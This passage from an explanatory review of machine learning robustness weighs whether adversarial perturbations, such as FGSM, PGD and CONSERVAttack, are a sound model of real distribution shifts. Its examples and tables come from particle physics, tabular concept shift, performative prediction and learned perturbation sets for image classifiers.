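These limits apply to the dataset rather than to each event. If one event's value changes from 1 to 3 and another's changes from 3 to 1, the histogram stays the same, although both values have changed by 2. CONSERVAttack can therefore include large changes that an ordinary budget would exclude, and it does not require that a real detector could produce them.

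Bechtle and colleagues tested the attack on two simulated tasks. The first used 30 features to separate Higgs boson events from background, and the second used 87 to tell whether jets came from pairs of top quarks or pairs of W bosons. They trained ten networks for each task and measured the fooling ratio, the share of events whose predicted label the attack changes. It averaged 0.89 on the Higgs task and 0.675 on the jet task.

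It is less clear that physicists would overlook the changes. On the jet task, the correlation table changed by an average of 18 percent relative to its overall size. Bechtle and colleagues had no threshold for a significant change and judged the plots by eye. When they held the attack to a stricter check, making it preserve a measure of dependence that includes nonlinear relations, the fooling ratio was noticeably lower than for the ordinary attack on equally small samples.

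Physicists can check only part of the data, called the control region, because they avoid looking at the region where a discovery might appear until the analysis is complete. Bechtle and colleagues therefore ran a version of the attack that preserved distributions and correlations only in the control region and could change everything else freely. It fooled the Higgs networks on nearly 80 percent of all events. The figure is high partly because the attack had no limits in the region where a discovery might appear, so it measures the weakness of the checks more than the likely effect of mismodelling.

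To test whether adversarial training reduces the damage, Bechtle and colleagues used perturbations computed against other networks of the same design, reasoning that a flaw in a simulation cannot depend on a classifier's exact weights. These perturbations fooled the standard Higgs networks on about 70 percent of events. After adversarial training, the figure was about 20 percent on average and 15 percent for the best round of retraining. A separate detector network, trained to recognize and discard perturbed events, lowered it to between 5 and 8 percent.

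Bechtle and colleagues computed the perturbations against the undefended networks, so neither defence faced an attack designed to defeat it. A new attack on a retrained network or on the detector might do more damage. The lower figures show less sensitivity to one set of perturbations, but they are not upper bounds on the damage to the defended networks.

### Whether recorded collisions look adversarial

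Bechtle and colleagues also used their detectors to test whether real collisions resemble perturbed events. They had trained the detectors on simulated jets to pass clean events and reject perturbed ones. They then ran them on collisions recorded in 2012 by the CMS experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, which they had processed in the same way as the simulated events and had not used in training. If recorded collisions differed from simulation in the way that perturbed events do, the detectors should have rejected many more of them.

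Even when Bechtle and colleagues required a confidence above 0.8 to pass an event as clean, the detectors passed about 80 percent of clean simulated events and almost the same share of recorded ones. Averaged over all detectors, the two shares were nearly identical, particularly at high thresholds. Bechtle and colleagues conclude that adversarial behaviour alone probably cannot explain why classifiers perform worse on recorded data than on simulation.

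They caution that the results on recorded events varied more from one detector to another. The detectors also rejected some recorded events, so some real events may not behave like simulated ones. Some clean simulated events may look adversarial too. On the jet task, more of them than chance would predict were rejected by two, three or four of the ten detectors.

The test is good evidence that CONSERVAttack does not describe the real shift in this task, but weaker evidence that the shift is harmless, because the detectors learned to recognize one attack. An event they don't flag can still differ from simulation in some other way. The test also did not measure the jet tagger's accuracy on recorded collisions.

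A real error can also do the same kind of damage as an attack without looking like one. *Modern Machine Learning for LHC Physicists* gives a simple case: 

an error of up to 10 percent in the energy of a jet's most energetic constituent. Depending on its sign, the error makes a top-quark tagger systematically more or less sure of its answer. *Modern Machine Learning for LHC Physicists* (2022) likens this to an adversarial attack, because the error falls on the very feature that dominates the tagger's output. Miscalibrated energy is an ordinary fault, so real damage may sometimes come close to the worst case.

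### Perturbations no larger than the measurement error

CONSERVAttack limits what the usual checks would reveal, but it does not limit perturbations to errors that a detector could make. Flek, Jungs and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Systematics in Neural Network Models for High Energy Physics*, added that restriction. Their PGD attack has to meet four conditions:

- Each feature stays within three standard deviations of its measurement uncertainty, which is 2 percent for momenta and 0.1 percent for angles in the first task below.
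- The distribution of each feature stays almost the same.
- The changes scatter around zero, as measurement errors should, instead of all going one way.
- The correlations between features stay the same.

To check the result, they trained another network to tell perturbed events from unperturbed ones. In the first task its AUC was 0.495, no better than guessing. CONSERVAttack would fail this check because Bechtle and colleagues' detectors caught most of its perturbed events.

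The table gives the AUC of three classifiers on simulated events, after standard training and after training on a mix of unperturbed and perturbed events.

| Task | Standard training, unperturbed | Standard training, perturbed | Mixed training, unperturbed | Mixed training, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-quark pairs or W pairs | 0.842 | 0.815 | 0.840 | 0.846 |
| Quark jets or gluon jets | 0.704 | 0.692 | 0.716 | 0.714 |
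| Missing energy above or below 60 GeV | 0.668 | 0.658 | 0.660 | 0.666 |

After standard training, the losses are only one to three points and come mostly from events already close to the decision threshold. A bound this tight is useful. In the first task, the network accepted 60.0 percent of top-quark events before the attack and 58.0 percent after it. At the same rate of background rejection, a simple rule based on the number and momentum of jets accepted 39.4 percent both times. The rule was more stable, but the network still accepted far more top-quark events under attack.

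Mixed training removed the measurable loss in all three tasks and caused little or none on unperturbed events. As with CONSERVAttack, the perturbations were aimed at the original network, so a new attack on the retrained network could still expose weaknesses. All the events were simulated, so it is unknown whether retraining would help on recorded collisions.

Flek and colleagues describe the loss as an envelope within their assumed uncertainties and say it does not imply a real bias of that size. The envelope also depends on the attack. When they repeated the first task with a different attack objective, the AUC fell less, to 0.822, but the share of top-quark events accepted fell more, to 57.2 percent. Neither attack found the worst case on both measures, although the differences were within statistical error.

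An attack of this kind can also test individual recorded events, whose true labels nobody knows. *MiniFool* (Flek, Janik and colleagues, 2025) applied one to data from IceCube, a neutrino detector in the ice at the South Pole. IceCube had reported seven candidate tau neutrinos, a rare type that at high energies comes almost entirely from distant space. The attack searches for a change that flips the classification, but penalizes each altered measurement in proportion to the square of the change divided by the measurement's uncertainty.

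With an uncertainty of 10 percent, which is roughly the real figure, the network's classification flipped for one of the seven candidates. The other six flipped only at about ten times that uncertainty, which the experiment rules out. In simulation, other neutrinos that the network had mistaken for tau neutrinos usually flipped as easily as the first candidate, while real tau neutrinos were as hard to flip as the other six. One doubtful event in seven is also consistent with IceCube's estimate of 0.5 background events among the candidates.

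This reading depends on knowing the measurement uncertainties. The same study attacked a jet tagger with more than 600 inputs but had no realistic uncertainties for them. The tagger's AUC fell from 0.932 to 0.887 at one attack strength and to 0.752 at a much higher one. Without measured uncertainties to limit the attack strength, the experiment can't show which of these figures bounds the real damage.

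### How far the bound can be trusted

Because FGSM and PGD can miss the worst perturbation in the set, the damage they find may not be a true upper bound. Suppose that a positive input has a score of

0.5 − δ + 700δ³

when one feature changes by δ, and that the budget is 0.1. At δ = 0 the score falls as δ rises, so FGSM moves the feature up by 0.1. The score there is 0.5 − 0.1 + 0.7 = 1.1, and the classifier looks safer than before. Moving the feature down by 0.1 gives 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.7 = −0.1, an error. A sensor that reads 0.1 too low would therefore do more damage than the attack that was supposed to bound it.

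PGD with small steps from the original input also misses this error. It stops near δ = 0.02, where the score reaches a shallow local minimum of 0.49. Only runs that start below about −0.02 find the error. About 39 percent of random starting points fall in that range, so repeated restarts would almost certainly find it. In a network with hundreds of inputs, no number of restarts can prove that no worse error exists. Nachman and Shimmin therefore describe the damage from any attack they find as only "a lower bound for the upper bound".

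A network's design can provide a real upper bound instead. Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2021), in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*, train networks whose output g satisfies

|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ λ‖x − y‖₁

for every pair of inputs x and y. The norm on the right is the sum of the absolute changes to all features, and λ is a limit that the developer chooses. A layer can magnify a change by no more than the largest sum of absolute weights in any column of its weight matrix. The method scales down the weights during training so that the product of these sums over all layers is at most λ. The activations between layers must not magnify changes either.

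The two-feature classifier with weights (2, −1) satisfies the inequality with λ = 2. If a sensor reads one feature 0.05 too low, the score can change by at most 2 × 0.05 = 0.1, whichever feature it is. If both features change by 0.1, the score can change by at most 0.3, so the bound of 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 is somewhat loose, though it holds without any search.

LHCb, another experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, uses such networks to decide which collisions to keep. It discards the rest, so a collision rejected by mistake cannot be recovered. *Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system* (Delaney, Schulte and colleagues, 2023) explains that the experiment sets λ to suit the detector's resolution, so that errors of that size cannot change the score much. Collisions with scores close to the threshold can still fall on the wrong side of it.

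Even a proven bound does not cover shifts outside the perturbation set. Nachman and Shimmin's attacks could change a particle's momentum and direction, but they could not split one particle into two or add new ones. These are exactly the processes that are hard to simulate.

*Accuracy versus precision in boosted top tagging with the ATLAS detector* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2024) shows how much this omission could matter. The collaboration, which runs another large detector at the collider, built its bound from known sources of error instead of an attack. It altered the simulation in one way at a time, for example by removing particle tracks, shifting energies or using a different model of how quarks turn into jets. It then tested taggers on each version and combined the changes in performance. For one tagger, the measured difference between simulation and recorded collisions was smaller than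 the bound at every jet momentum tested.

The models of how quarks turn into jets contributed the most, and errors in the detector's measurements were small by comparison. An attack with a budget based on measurement error covers only the smaller source. A tagger could withstand every such perturbation and still lose accuracy because the simulation produces the wrong number of particles in a jet.

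## The case that real shifts differ in kind from adversarial perturbations

Critics think that adversarial perturbations cannot imitate most real shifts, such as the wrong number of particles in a jet. They argue that real shifts do not follow a model's gradient, often exceed the usual perturbation budgets, move many inputs together, and can change which label is correct.

### Direction

Suppose a linear score has 613 features, about as many inputs as the jet tagger in the MiniFool study, and every weight is +1 or −1. With ε = 0.01, FGSM moves every feature in the harmful direction, which changes the score by 613 × 0.01 = 6.13. If each feature instead moves up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the changes cancel. The standard deviation of the total change is then 0.01 × √613, or about 0.25, roughly 1/25 of the worst case. The probability that random signs do even half as much damage as FGSM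 is below one in 10³³.

The distance to the nearest adversarial example is therefore a poor guide to how likely an ordinary error is to change a prediction. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, make this case against earlier work that proposed the distance as a general measure of robustness. For example, suppose the classifier with weights (2, −1) gives an input a score of 0.8. The nearest adversarial example is the same whichever feature has measurement error, but the probability that the prediction changes is different. If only the first feature has error, with a standard deviation of 0.4, the prediction changes when that feature reads at least one standard deviation too low, which has a probability of 16 percent. If only the second feature has an error of that size, it must read at least two standard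 deviations too high, which has a probability of 2 percent.

Scher and Trügler recommend modelling the likely errors for each input, drawing many samples from that model and counting how often the prediction changes. This method works only with few features, and its result is wrong if the errors in deployment differ from the modelled ones.

Independent noise is also an unusually mild kind of shift. Suppose 400 of the 613 weights are +1 and 213 are −1, and a fault raises every feature by 0.01. The score then changes by 0.01 × (400 − 213) = 1.87, over seven times the standard deviation when the signs of the errors are random. Random errors can also match the attack if they are large enough, since errors of 0.25 per feature typically change the score by 6.2. The direction argument is a good objection to treating perturbed data as if it resembled deployment data, but not to using an attack as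 a bound.

### Size

Many harmless changes to an image are very large by the usual measures. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Brightening it by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 leaves the correct label as obvious as before, but it changes each number by 0.1 and moves the image 0.1 × √150,528, or about 39, in L2 distance. Common budgets for such images are near 4/255 (about 0.016) under L∞ and 3 under L2, so the brightening is about 6 times the L∞ budget and 13 times the L2 budget.

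Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, give the example of moving an image sideways by one pixel, which a person would hardly notice. If the image has a single sharp vertical edge between black and white, the move changes 672 pixel values by the full range. The change has an L2 norm of about 26 and an L∞ norm of 1, the largest L∞ norm possible.

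A larger budget would include these changes, but it would include much else too. Gilmer and colleagues point out that images at the same distance from an original can range from nearly indistinguishable to obviously different. The cost of a large budget also appears in the theory. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, bound the extra loss that a DRO model suffers in deployment by

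L · (distance from the set to the deployment distribution) + C(r) + a remainder

Here L is the limit on how steeply the loss can rise, r is the radius of the set of distributions, and C(r) is how much performance is lost by guarding against all of them. If the deployment distribution lies 0.3 from the training distribution, a radius of 0.1 leaves a gap of 0.2, and a radius of 0.3 closes it. Increasing the radius further only raises C(r).

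Li and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation of ten shops that must order stock before demand rises. Advance orders cost as little as 5 per unit, and emergency orders cost 30. When the advance price was 5 and the rise in demand was overestimated, the DRO plan included so much stock that its total cost was well above that of a plan that ignored the shift.

Most shifts in photographs therefore fall outside the guarantee, though a network may still handle brighter images well. The size argument is weak where errors are small, as with the measurement errors in the particle physics studies.

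### Structure

FGSM chooses a sign separately for each feature of each input. For an image with 150,528 values, an L∞ budget of 0.1 allows 2^150,528 ways to change every value by exactly 0.1. Two of these are uniform brightening and uniform darkening. A real change in lighting, a new lens or a miscalibrated sensor usually affects many features in a coordinated way, and often affects every input in the same way.

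FGSM also uses the label, which a faulty instrument cannot do. Suppose a classifier with weights (2, −1) gives a score of 0.2 to the half of the inputs that are positive and −0.2 to the half that are negative. If an instrument reads the first feature 0.1 too low and the second 0.1 too high on every input, every score falls by 0.3, to −0.1 for the positives and −0.5 for the negatives. Accuracy drops from 100 to 50 percent, but every positive still scores above every negative, so the AUC stays at 1 and moving the threshold to −0.3 restores full accuracy.

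With ε = 0.1, FGSM moves the positives to −0.1 as well, but it raises the negatives to 0.1. Accuracy and AUC fall to zero, and no threshold can repair the classifier. A developer who relied on FGSM would conclude that the model was useless under errors of this size, even though recalibration alone would fix the real fault.

Nachman and Shimmin's second attack partly avoided this problem by applying one learned rule to every jet. Bechtle and colleagues' detectors passed recorded collisions about as often as clean simulated ones, which is some direct evidence for the critics' view. But the worst-case guarantee still covers any coordinated shift within the perturbation budget.

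### Labels

Concept shift changes the correct label for the same input, which adversarial attacks keep fixed. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a large American online retailer that wanted to predict which new customers would not buy again within a year. The retailer trained a model on people who first bought between January and September 2012, then used it on people who first bought from October 2013 onward.

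Between the collection of the training data and the later data, the company launched its first "buy one, get two free" offer. Earlier discounts had never exceeded 20 percent. In the training data, large discounts sent by email were associated with a higher risk of losing the customer, but in the later data they were associated with a lower risk.

Suppose 70 percent of customers with large discounts leave in the period before the offer, and 30 percent leave in the period after it. A model that predicts they will leave is right 70 percent of the time in the first period and 30 percent in the second. Adversarial training cannot prepare the model for this, however large the perturbations, because the inputs stay the same and only the share of customers who leave changes. With no other information about these customers, no fixed model can do well in both periods, because any change to its predictions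 that raises accuracy in one period lowers it in the other.

Concept shift appears to be common in tabular data (data arranged in rows and columns). Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, built a benchmark called WhyShift from US census records, taxi trips and traffic accidents. They trained 22 algorithms in more than 86,000 configurations and tested them mostly on data from a different place or year.

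To find out why accuracy fell, they used a method that Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky introduced in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023). If p(x) and q(x) are the densities of an input in the training and deployment data, the method gives the input a weight proportional to

p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

This weight is high only for inputs that are common in both the training and deployment data. If the model does worse on these shared inputs with deployment labels than with training labels, the difference is due to concept shift. The rest of the drop in performance is due to changes in the inputs.

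The table shows the seven shifts that Liu and colleagues examined most closely. The last column, R², measures how well a configuration's accuracy on the original data predicts its accuracy on the new data, where 1 is a perfect linear fit.

| Prediction task and shift | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to concept shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
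| Change of address, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi trip length, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accident severity, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, younger to older people (constructed) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

In 169 pairs of training and deployment data where performance dropped by more than 8 points, concept shift was the main cause in 80 or 87 percent (the paper gives both figures). Where concept shift dominated, good performance on the original data was a weak guide to performance on the new data. This is not true of all tabular data, since *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) found a linear trend between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the new data across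 15 tasks.

Concept shift can occur when the data omit a relevant feature, because the relation between the recorded features and income may then differ from place to place. This happened to the California model in Puerto Rico. Its errors there were concentrated among college-educated people in fields such as business and education, whose work often depends on language, but the data did not record how well people spoke English. When Liu and colleagues added this feature, the performance drop shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. Adding it did not significantly help in South Dakota.

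Liu and colleagues expect strong concept shift to be rarer in photographs, because the pixels usually contain most of what a person needs to choose the label. The label argument is therefore much weaker for image classifiers than for models of income, health or customer behaviour.

### How worst-case training fares under concept shift

In WhyShift, Liu and colleagues found that DRO methods were competitive on three of the seven shifts in the table and did worse on the other four. The results depended heavily on the methods' settings and improved notably when the researchers chose those settings using data from the deployment distribution. In a 2025 expansion of the study to 172 pairs and 45 methods, robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and its tuning mattered more than the set of distributions or its radius.

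These results are only indirect evidence about FGSM, because the DRO methods in the original study guard against changes in the proportions of training examples and do not move the inputs. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) includes five DRO methods, one of which is Wasserstein DRO, the family to which adversarial training belongs. Its tests cover 7,650 pairs of US states, territories and districts on three census tasks.

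Their own method writes each table row as a sentence, uses a language model to turn the sentence into a list of numbers, and trains a small network on those numbers. Among pairs with a clear winner, it beat every method that used the original table, including all five kinds of DRO, in 85 percent of pairs for income, 78 percent for changes of address and 45 percent for public health insurance.

On the insurance task, retraining the small network on 32 labelled examples from the new state further improved performance, by 1.2 points on average over all 2,550 pairs and by 5.4 points over the 500 hardest. These examples contain direct information about how inputs relate to labels in the new state, which perturbations of the old data cannot supply.

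Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) can work well when the set of distributions it trains against matches the shift. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) simulated four groups whose proportions changed while the data within each group stayed the same. Two groups made up 90 percent of the training data, but all four were equally common in the test data. TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data, averaged about 66 percent accuracy across the groups but 31 percent on the worst one.

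Kim and colleagues estimated the groups by clustering. They then trained 0.016 percent of TabPFN's parameters to minimize the loss on the worst mixture of groups, which improved accuracy on the worst group. TabPFN predicts by weighting labelled examples. For a typical test case from a minority group, the share of that weight on examples from its own group rose from 23 to 56 percent.

Duan and colleagues also favour DRO, despite the reversal they documented. They recommend planning for bad cases in general by using DRO, testing models on simulated shifts, and reporting worst-case as well as average results. That advice is sound, but developers must still decide which bad cases to simulate. The retailer's researchers eventually dealt with the reversal by updating the model with new data.

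### Whether real attackers use small perturbations

Gilmer, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that small budgets can rarely be justified as a description of what real attackers do. In more than fifty papers on defences, the attacker receives a random input and may change it only within a small norm. The group looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need a change that nobody could distinguish from the original, and found no compelling example.

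Real attackers usually have more freedom. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers don't mind. Spammers design images from scratch to get past a filter. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Even without an attacker, the car must handle signs that have blown down and pedestrians whose shirts show road signs.

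This criticism is about security, and Gilmer and colleagues exempt research that uses perturbations to improve generalization. But it removes one possible justification for modelling deployment with small perturbation budgets. A developer who can't identify a realistic attacker needs evidence that small perturbations help with the shifts that do occur.

### Shifts that depend on the model

The best reply to the critics is that some real shifts do occur in response to the model. Spammers change their messages when a filter blocks them, and loan applicants change their finances to suit a scoring rule. Researchers call this performative prediction, because using the model changes the data it receives. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and treats adversarial attacks as a special case.

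The theory describes the response with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the data that will follow from deploying a model with weights θ. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it causes would leave it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest possible value of

E over z from D(θ) of [L(θ, z)]

where z is an input with its label. The weights appear twice, because they determine both the predictions and the data.

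This formula equals the adversarial training loss if D(θ) consists of the training inputs after an attacker has moved each one to its worst point within ε. Adversarial training therefore optimizes the model for a world where every input changes in response to the model, as an attacker would change it. In such a world, the objection that nothing in a real shift follows the gradient does not hold.

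People who adapt to a model seldom behave like FGSM. Suppose a bank lends to anyone with a positive score. FGSM would lower the scores of applicants who would repay and raise the scores of those who would default. Real applicants of both kinds try to raise their scores. If an applicant who would repay raises a score of −0.2 by 0.3, the bank approves the loan, which corrects the model's error.

The response to a model's predictions can also change the label. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a bank that charges higher interest to customers with a high predicted risk, which makes them more likely to default. An attack that keeps labels fixed does not model this effect.

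Some shifts depend on the model even though nobody is trying to manipulate it. If a navigation app predicts that a side road will be fast, many drivers take it and it becomes slow. Suppose the journey takes 40 − 0.5p minutes when the app predicts p minutes. A prediction of 20 leads to a journey of 30, a prediction of 30 leads to one of 25, and repeated retraining settles at about 26.7. The app reaches a stable prediction by retraining on how drivers respond, without any worst-case perturbation.

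Spam is a closer match, because spammers do want the filter to make mistakes. But only spammers have a reason to evade the filter, while FGSM would also alter legitimate messages so that the filter marks them as spam. Gilmer and colleagues add that if spammers settle on a trick that does not depend on the current filter, the filter's developers can collect examples and train on them. Anticipating attacks is most useful when spammers keep adjusting to each new version of the filter, and the perturbations must then reflect what a spammer can change while still delivering the advertisement.

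## The case for keeping the worst case but changing what may be perturbed

A small norm ball is a poor description of snow, but a developer can still train a model on the worst snow it is likely to meet. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, keep the min-max formula of adversarial training and change only the perturbation:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, G(x, δ), y) ]

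The function G takes an input x and one or more numbers δ and returns a changed input. Δ is the set of values that δ may take. Ordinary adversarial training is the special case G(x, δ) = x + δ, where δ contains one number for every pixel. For rotation, δ is a single angle. For the background colour of a handwritten digit, δ contains three numbers, the amounts of red, green and blue.

Restricting the directions of change allows much larger changes. For example, the classifier with weights (2, −1) gives one input a score of 0.8. If the only realistic shift adds the same amount δ to both features, as brightening does, the score changes by 2δ − δ = δ, so a shift of up to 0.5 either way leaves the score at 0.3 or more. An L∞ budget of 0.5 would also allow the features to move in opposite directions, which can lower the score to −0.7. Training against that budget would force the model to resist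 changes that never happen.

This approach addresses the critics' points about size and structure, but not about labels. The formula keeps the label y fixed, so no choice of G can represent concept shift.

### Learning the set from pairs of images

Nobody can write down a formula that turns a clear street into a foggy one, so G usually has to come from data. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, learn it from pairs that show the same image before and after a change. They use a conditional variational autoencoder, a combination of three networks:

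1. An encoder receives both images of a pair and summarizes the difference between them in a short list of numbers, the latent vector z.
2. A generator g receives the original image and z, and tries to rebuild the changed image.
3. A prior network receives only the original image and predicts which latent vectors are likely.

Training reduces the error in the rebuilt images and keeps the encoder's vectors close to the prior network's predictions. With z measured relative to those predictions, the perturbation set is then

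S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }

The budget ε limits the length of the latent vector z instead of the change in the pixels. To attack a classifier, PGD searches over z, and the generator turns each vector into an image.

Wong and Kolter proved that if training goes well enough, the set contains a close approximation of real changed images with high probability. They did not prove that every image in the set resembles a real shift. Some may not, because a generator can be accurate on average and still produce an unrealistic image from a nearby vector.

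Their first experiment used 12 of the synthetic corruptions in CIFAR10-C at the highest severity, leaving out the three kinds of noise. They also tested on three corruptions not used in training: Gaussian blur, spatter and altered colour saturation. The last column of the table gives accuracy under an attack on the latent vector with ε = 3.9, a budget large enough for half of the real corruptions. All figures are percentages.

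| Training method | Clean images | 12 corruptions | 3 new corruptions | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 17.8 |
| L2 adversarial | 90.8 | 74.4 | 82.8 | 48.1 |
| L∞ adversarial | 89.7 | 71.2 | 80.3 | 50.7 |
| Directly on corrupted images | 90.6 | 87.7 | 85.0 | 37.2 |
| Random samples from the learned set | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 63.3 |
| Adversarial, learned set | 94.6 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 66.1 |

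The comparison with L2 and L∞ training is uneven, as Wong and Kolter acknowledge, because those models were not trained on corrupted images. Training directly on the corrupted images is a fairer baseline because it used the same data. The learned set improved accuracy over that baseline by about 3 points on the 12 corruptions and about 5 on the new ones, probably because the generator also produces mixtures and intermediate degrees of the corruptions. The worst-case search added almost nothing to this gain, since training on random samples from the set worked equally well except under attack.

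The second experiment used photographs of about a thousand scenes, each taken under 25 real lighting conditions. The task was to label every pixel with its material, such as fabric or plastic. A network trained under one fixed light labelled 37.2 percent of pixels correctly when the lighting varied. Adversarial training with a learned set raised this to 41.7 percent, but simply training on photographs from all the lighting conditions raised it to 45.2 percent. Under latent attacks, adversarial training did better at all three budgets tested, by 1.4 points at the smallest and 8.3 at the largest. At the largest budget, some of the attacked images had unrealistically dark shadows that hid the objects.

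### Learning the set from unpaired images

Pairs are hard to collect outdoors, where a photographer would have to return to the same scene in sun and snow. Robey and colleagues need only two collections of unlabeled images, such as street signs in sun and street signs in snow, and the scenes don't have to match. They train an image-translation network, MUNIT, which represents an image's content separately from its conditions. The network can then turn one sunny sign into many snowy ones by keeping the content and varying the conditions. The vector δ that controls the conditions usually has two to eight entries.

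They then train the classifier in one of three ways. The first draws several random values of δ for a batch of images and keeps the draw with the highest loss. The second uses gradient steps to find a harmful δ, as PGD does. The third trains on all the random draws without looking for the worst.

The table gives the percent accuracy of models trained on labelled images from the original condition and tested on the new one. The house numbers come from SVHN, and the traffic signs from GTSRB and CURE-TSR. In the first four rows, the images in both conditions are real photographs, which Robey and colleagues sorted by brightness or contrast.

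| Shift | Standard training | PGD training on pixels | Worst of several random δ | Gradient search for δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, dark to bright | 30.5 | 36.2 | 70.9 | 52.2 |
| House numbers, low to high contrast | 55.9 | 57.9 | 74.3 | 55.2 |
| GTSRB signs, dark to bright | 40.3 | 34.7 | 50.4 | 64.8 |
| GTSRB signs, low to high contrast | 44.5 | 41.9 | 68.4 | 55.1 |
| CURE-TSR signs, snow | 52.0 | 53.0 | 74.0 | 72.3 |
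| CURE-TSR signs, haze | 57.2 | 50.9 | 72.5 | 74.6 |
| CURE-TSR signs, rain | 62.6 | 62.3 | 75.2 | 75.3 |

PGD training on pixels changed accuracy by between −6 and +6 points and lowered it in four of the seven tests. Keeping the worst of several random draws raised accuracy by 10 to 40 points. This is strong evidence that the choice of perturbation set matters, though part of the gain must come from the unlabelled images of the new condition, which standard and PGD training did not use. The domain adaptation method ADDA used them too, but it is a weak competitor here because it did worse than standard training in six of the seven tests.

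The result also depends on how realistic the generator's images are. Robey and colleagues saved copies of one translation network at different stages of its training and used each copy to train a classifier. After 10 steps, the network produced almost nothing but noise, and the classifier trained with that copy was about as accurate as one with standard training. Accuracy rose as the generated images became more realistic.

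Separately learned generators can also be combined by feeding the output of one into another. On ImageNet photographs with changes in both brightness and contrast, this raised accuracy from 13.6 to 49.9 percent, although no training image showed both changes at once.

### Attacks through networks built for other purposes

A developer with no examples of the shift can use a network trained for a different task. *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (Calian, Stimberg and colleagues, 2021) uses image-to-image networks, such as one that sharpens low-resolution pictures. Such a network normally returns almost the same picture, but small changes to its weights alter the output's colours, textures or sharpness.

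The AdversarialAugment attack searches for the changes to an image-to-image network's weights that most increase the classifier's loss. In each layer, the change can be at most a set fraction of the size of the existing weights, typically 1.5 percent. A further check limits how much the picture's structure may change. The classifier then trains on the resulting pictures.

The table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR10-C, averaged over all levels of severity, for the version that uses the sharpening network.

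| Training method | Clean images | All corruptions | Noise | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.2 | 70.6 | 57.1 | 80.3 |
| L∞ adversarial | 86.1 | 76.4 | 79.4 | 74.1 |
| L2 adversarial | 91.0 | 82.6 | 86.1 | 80.7 |
| AdversarialAugment | 93.4 | 84.5 | 73.2 | 89.2 |

AdversarialAugment was only 2 points better than L2 training overall, but the two methods helped with different corruptions. L2 training was far better on noise, where each pixel changes separately, but made almost no difference in bad weather, where AdversarialAugment was 8.5 points better. Each method did best on corruptions that resemble its own perturbations, as expected if the perturbation set is what matters.

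A badly chosen network gives no benefit. When Calian and colleagues used a network built for image compression, accuracy on corrupted images was 70.9 percent, about the same as with standard training, and accuracy on clean images dropped to 75.2 percent. They suspect that this network blurs such small images too much.

They also checked whether the borrowed networks could reproduce the real corruptions. They adjusted the weights to make the output for a clean image look as much as possible like the corrupted version. This worked well for most corruptions but not for snow or brightness. The test penalized large weight changes but didn't impose the limit used in training, so a close match doesn't show that the corruption was among the perturbations allowed in training.

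Random edits designed by hand did better than AdversarialAugment alone. AugMix, which blends several simple random edits of an image, reached 87.7 percent accuracy on the corruptions. AugMix combined with DeepAugment, which passes images through randomly altered networks, reached 92.0 percent, and adding AdversarialAugment to both raised this only to 92.2. The addition helped more on ImageNet-C, where it reduced the error score from 70.1 to 62.9, on a scale where an older reference network scores 100.

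### Whether the search for the worst case is still needed

Random sampling often matched or beat gradient search in these experiments. In another house-number test by Robey and colleagues, taking five gradient steps instead of one lowered accuracy from 81.9 to 75.6 percent, while increasing the number of random draws changed accuracy little. One possible reason is that a search over a few variables keeps finding the same extreme condition, so the classifier trains on less varied images.

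The search is more useful when the important variations are rare. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019) show this in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, using StyleGAN, an image generator whose code has separate parts for coarse and fine features. For faces, the coarse part controls features such as pose, and the fine part mainly controls colour. The method finds a code that reproduces each training image. It then keeps the coarse part, which may determine the label, and searches for the fine part that most increases the classifier's loss.

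Gowal and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits coloured red, green or blue. Colour was correlated with the digit in the training data but random in the test data. They varied how often red digits appeared in the data used to train StyleGAN, and compared the search with choosing the fine part at random. The table gives the accuracy of a linear classifier in percent.

| Colours in StyleGAN's training data | Random choice | Worst-case search |
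|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 88.6 | 85.1 |
| 99 percent red | 83.2 | 85.0 |
| 99.9 percent red | 53.6 | 85.0 |

Random choice worked better than the search when all the colours were common. When only one digit in a thousand was green or blue, random choice seldom produced those colours, but the search found them because the classifier misclassified them. A developer whose data contain very few night scenes is in a similar position.

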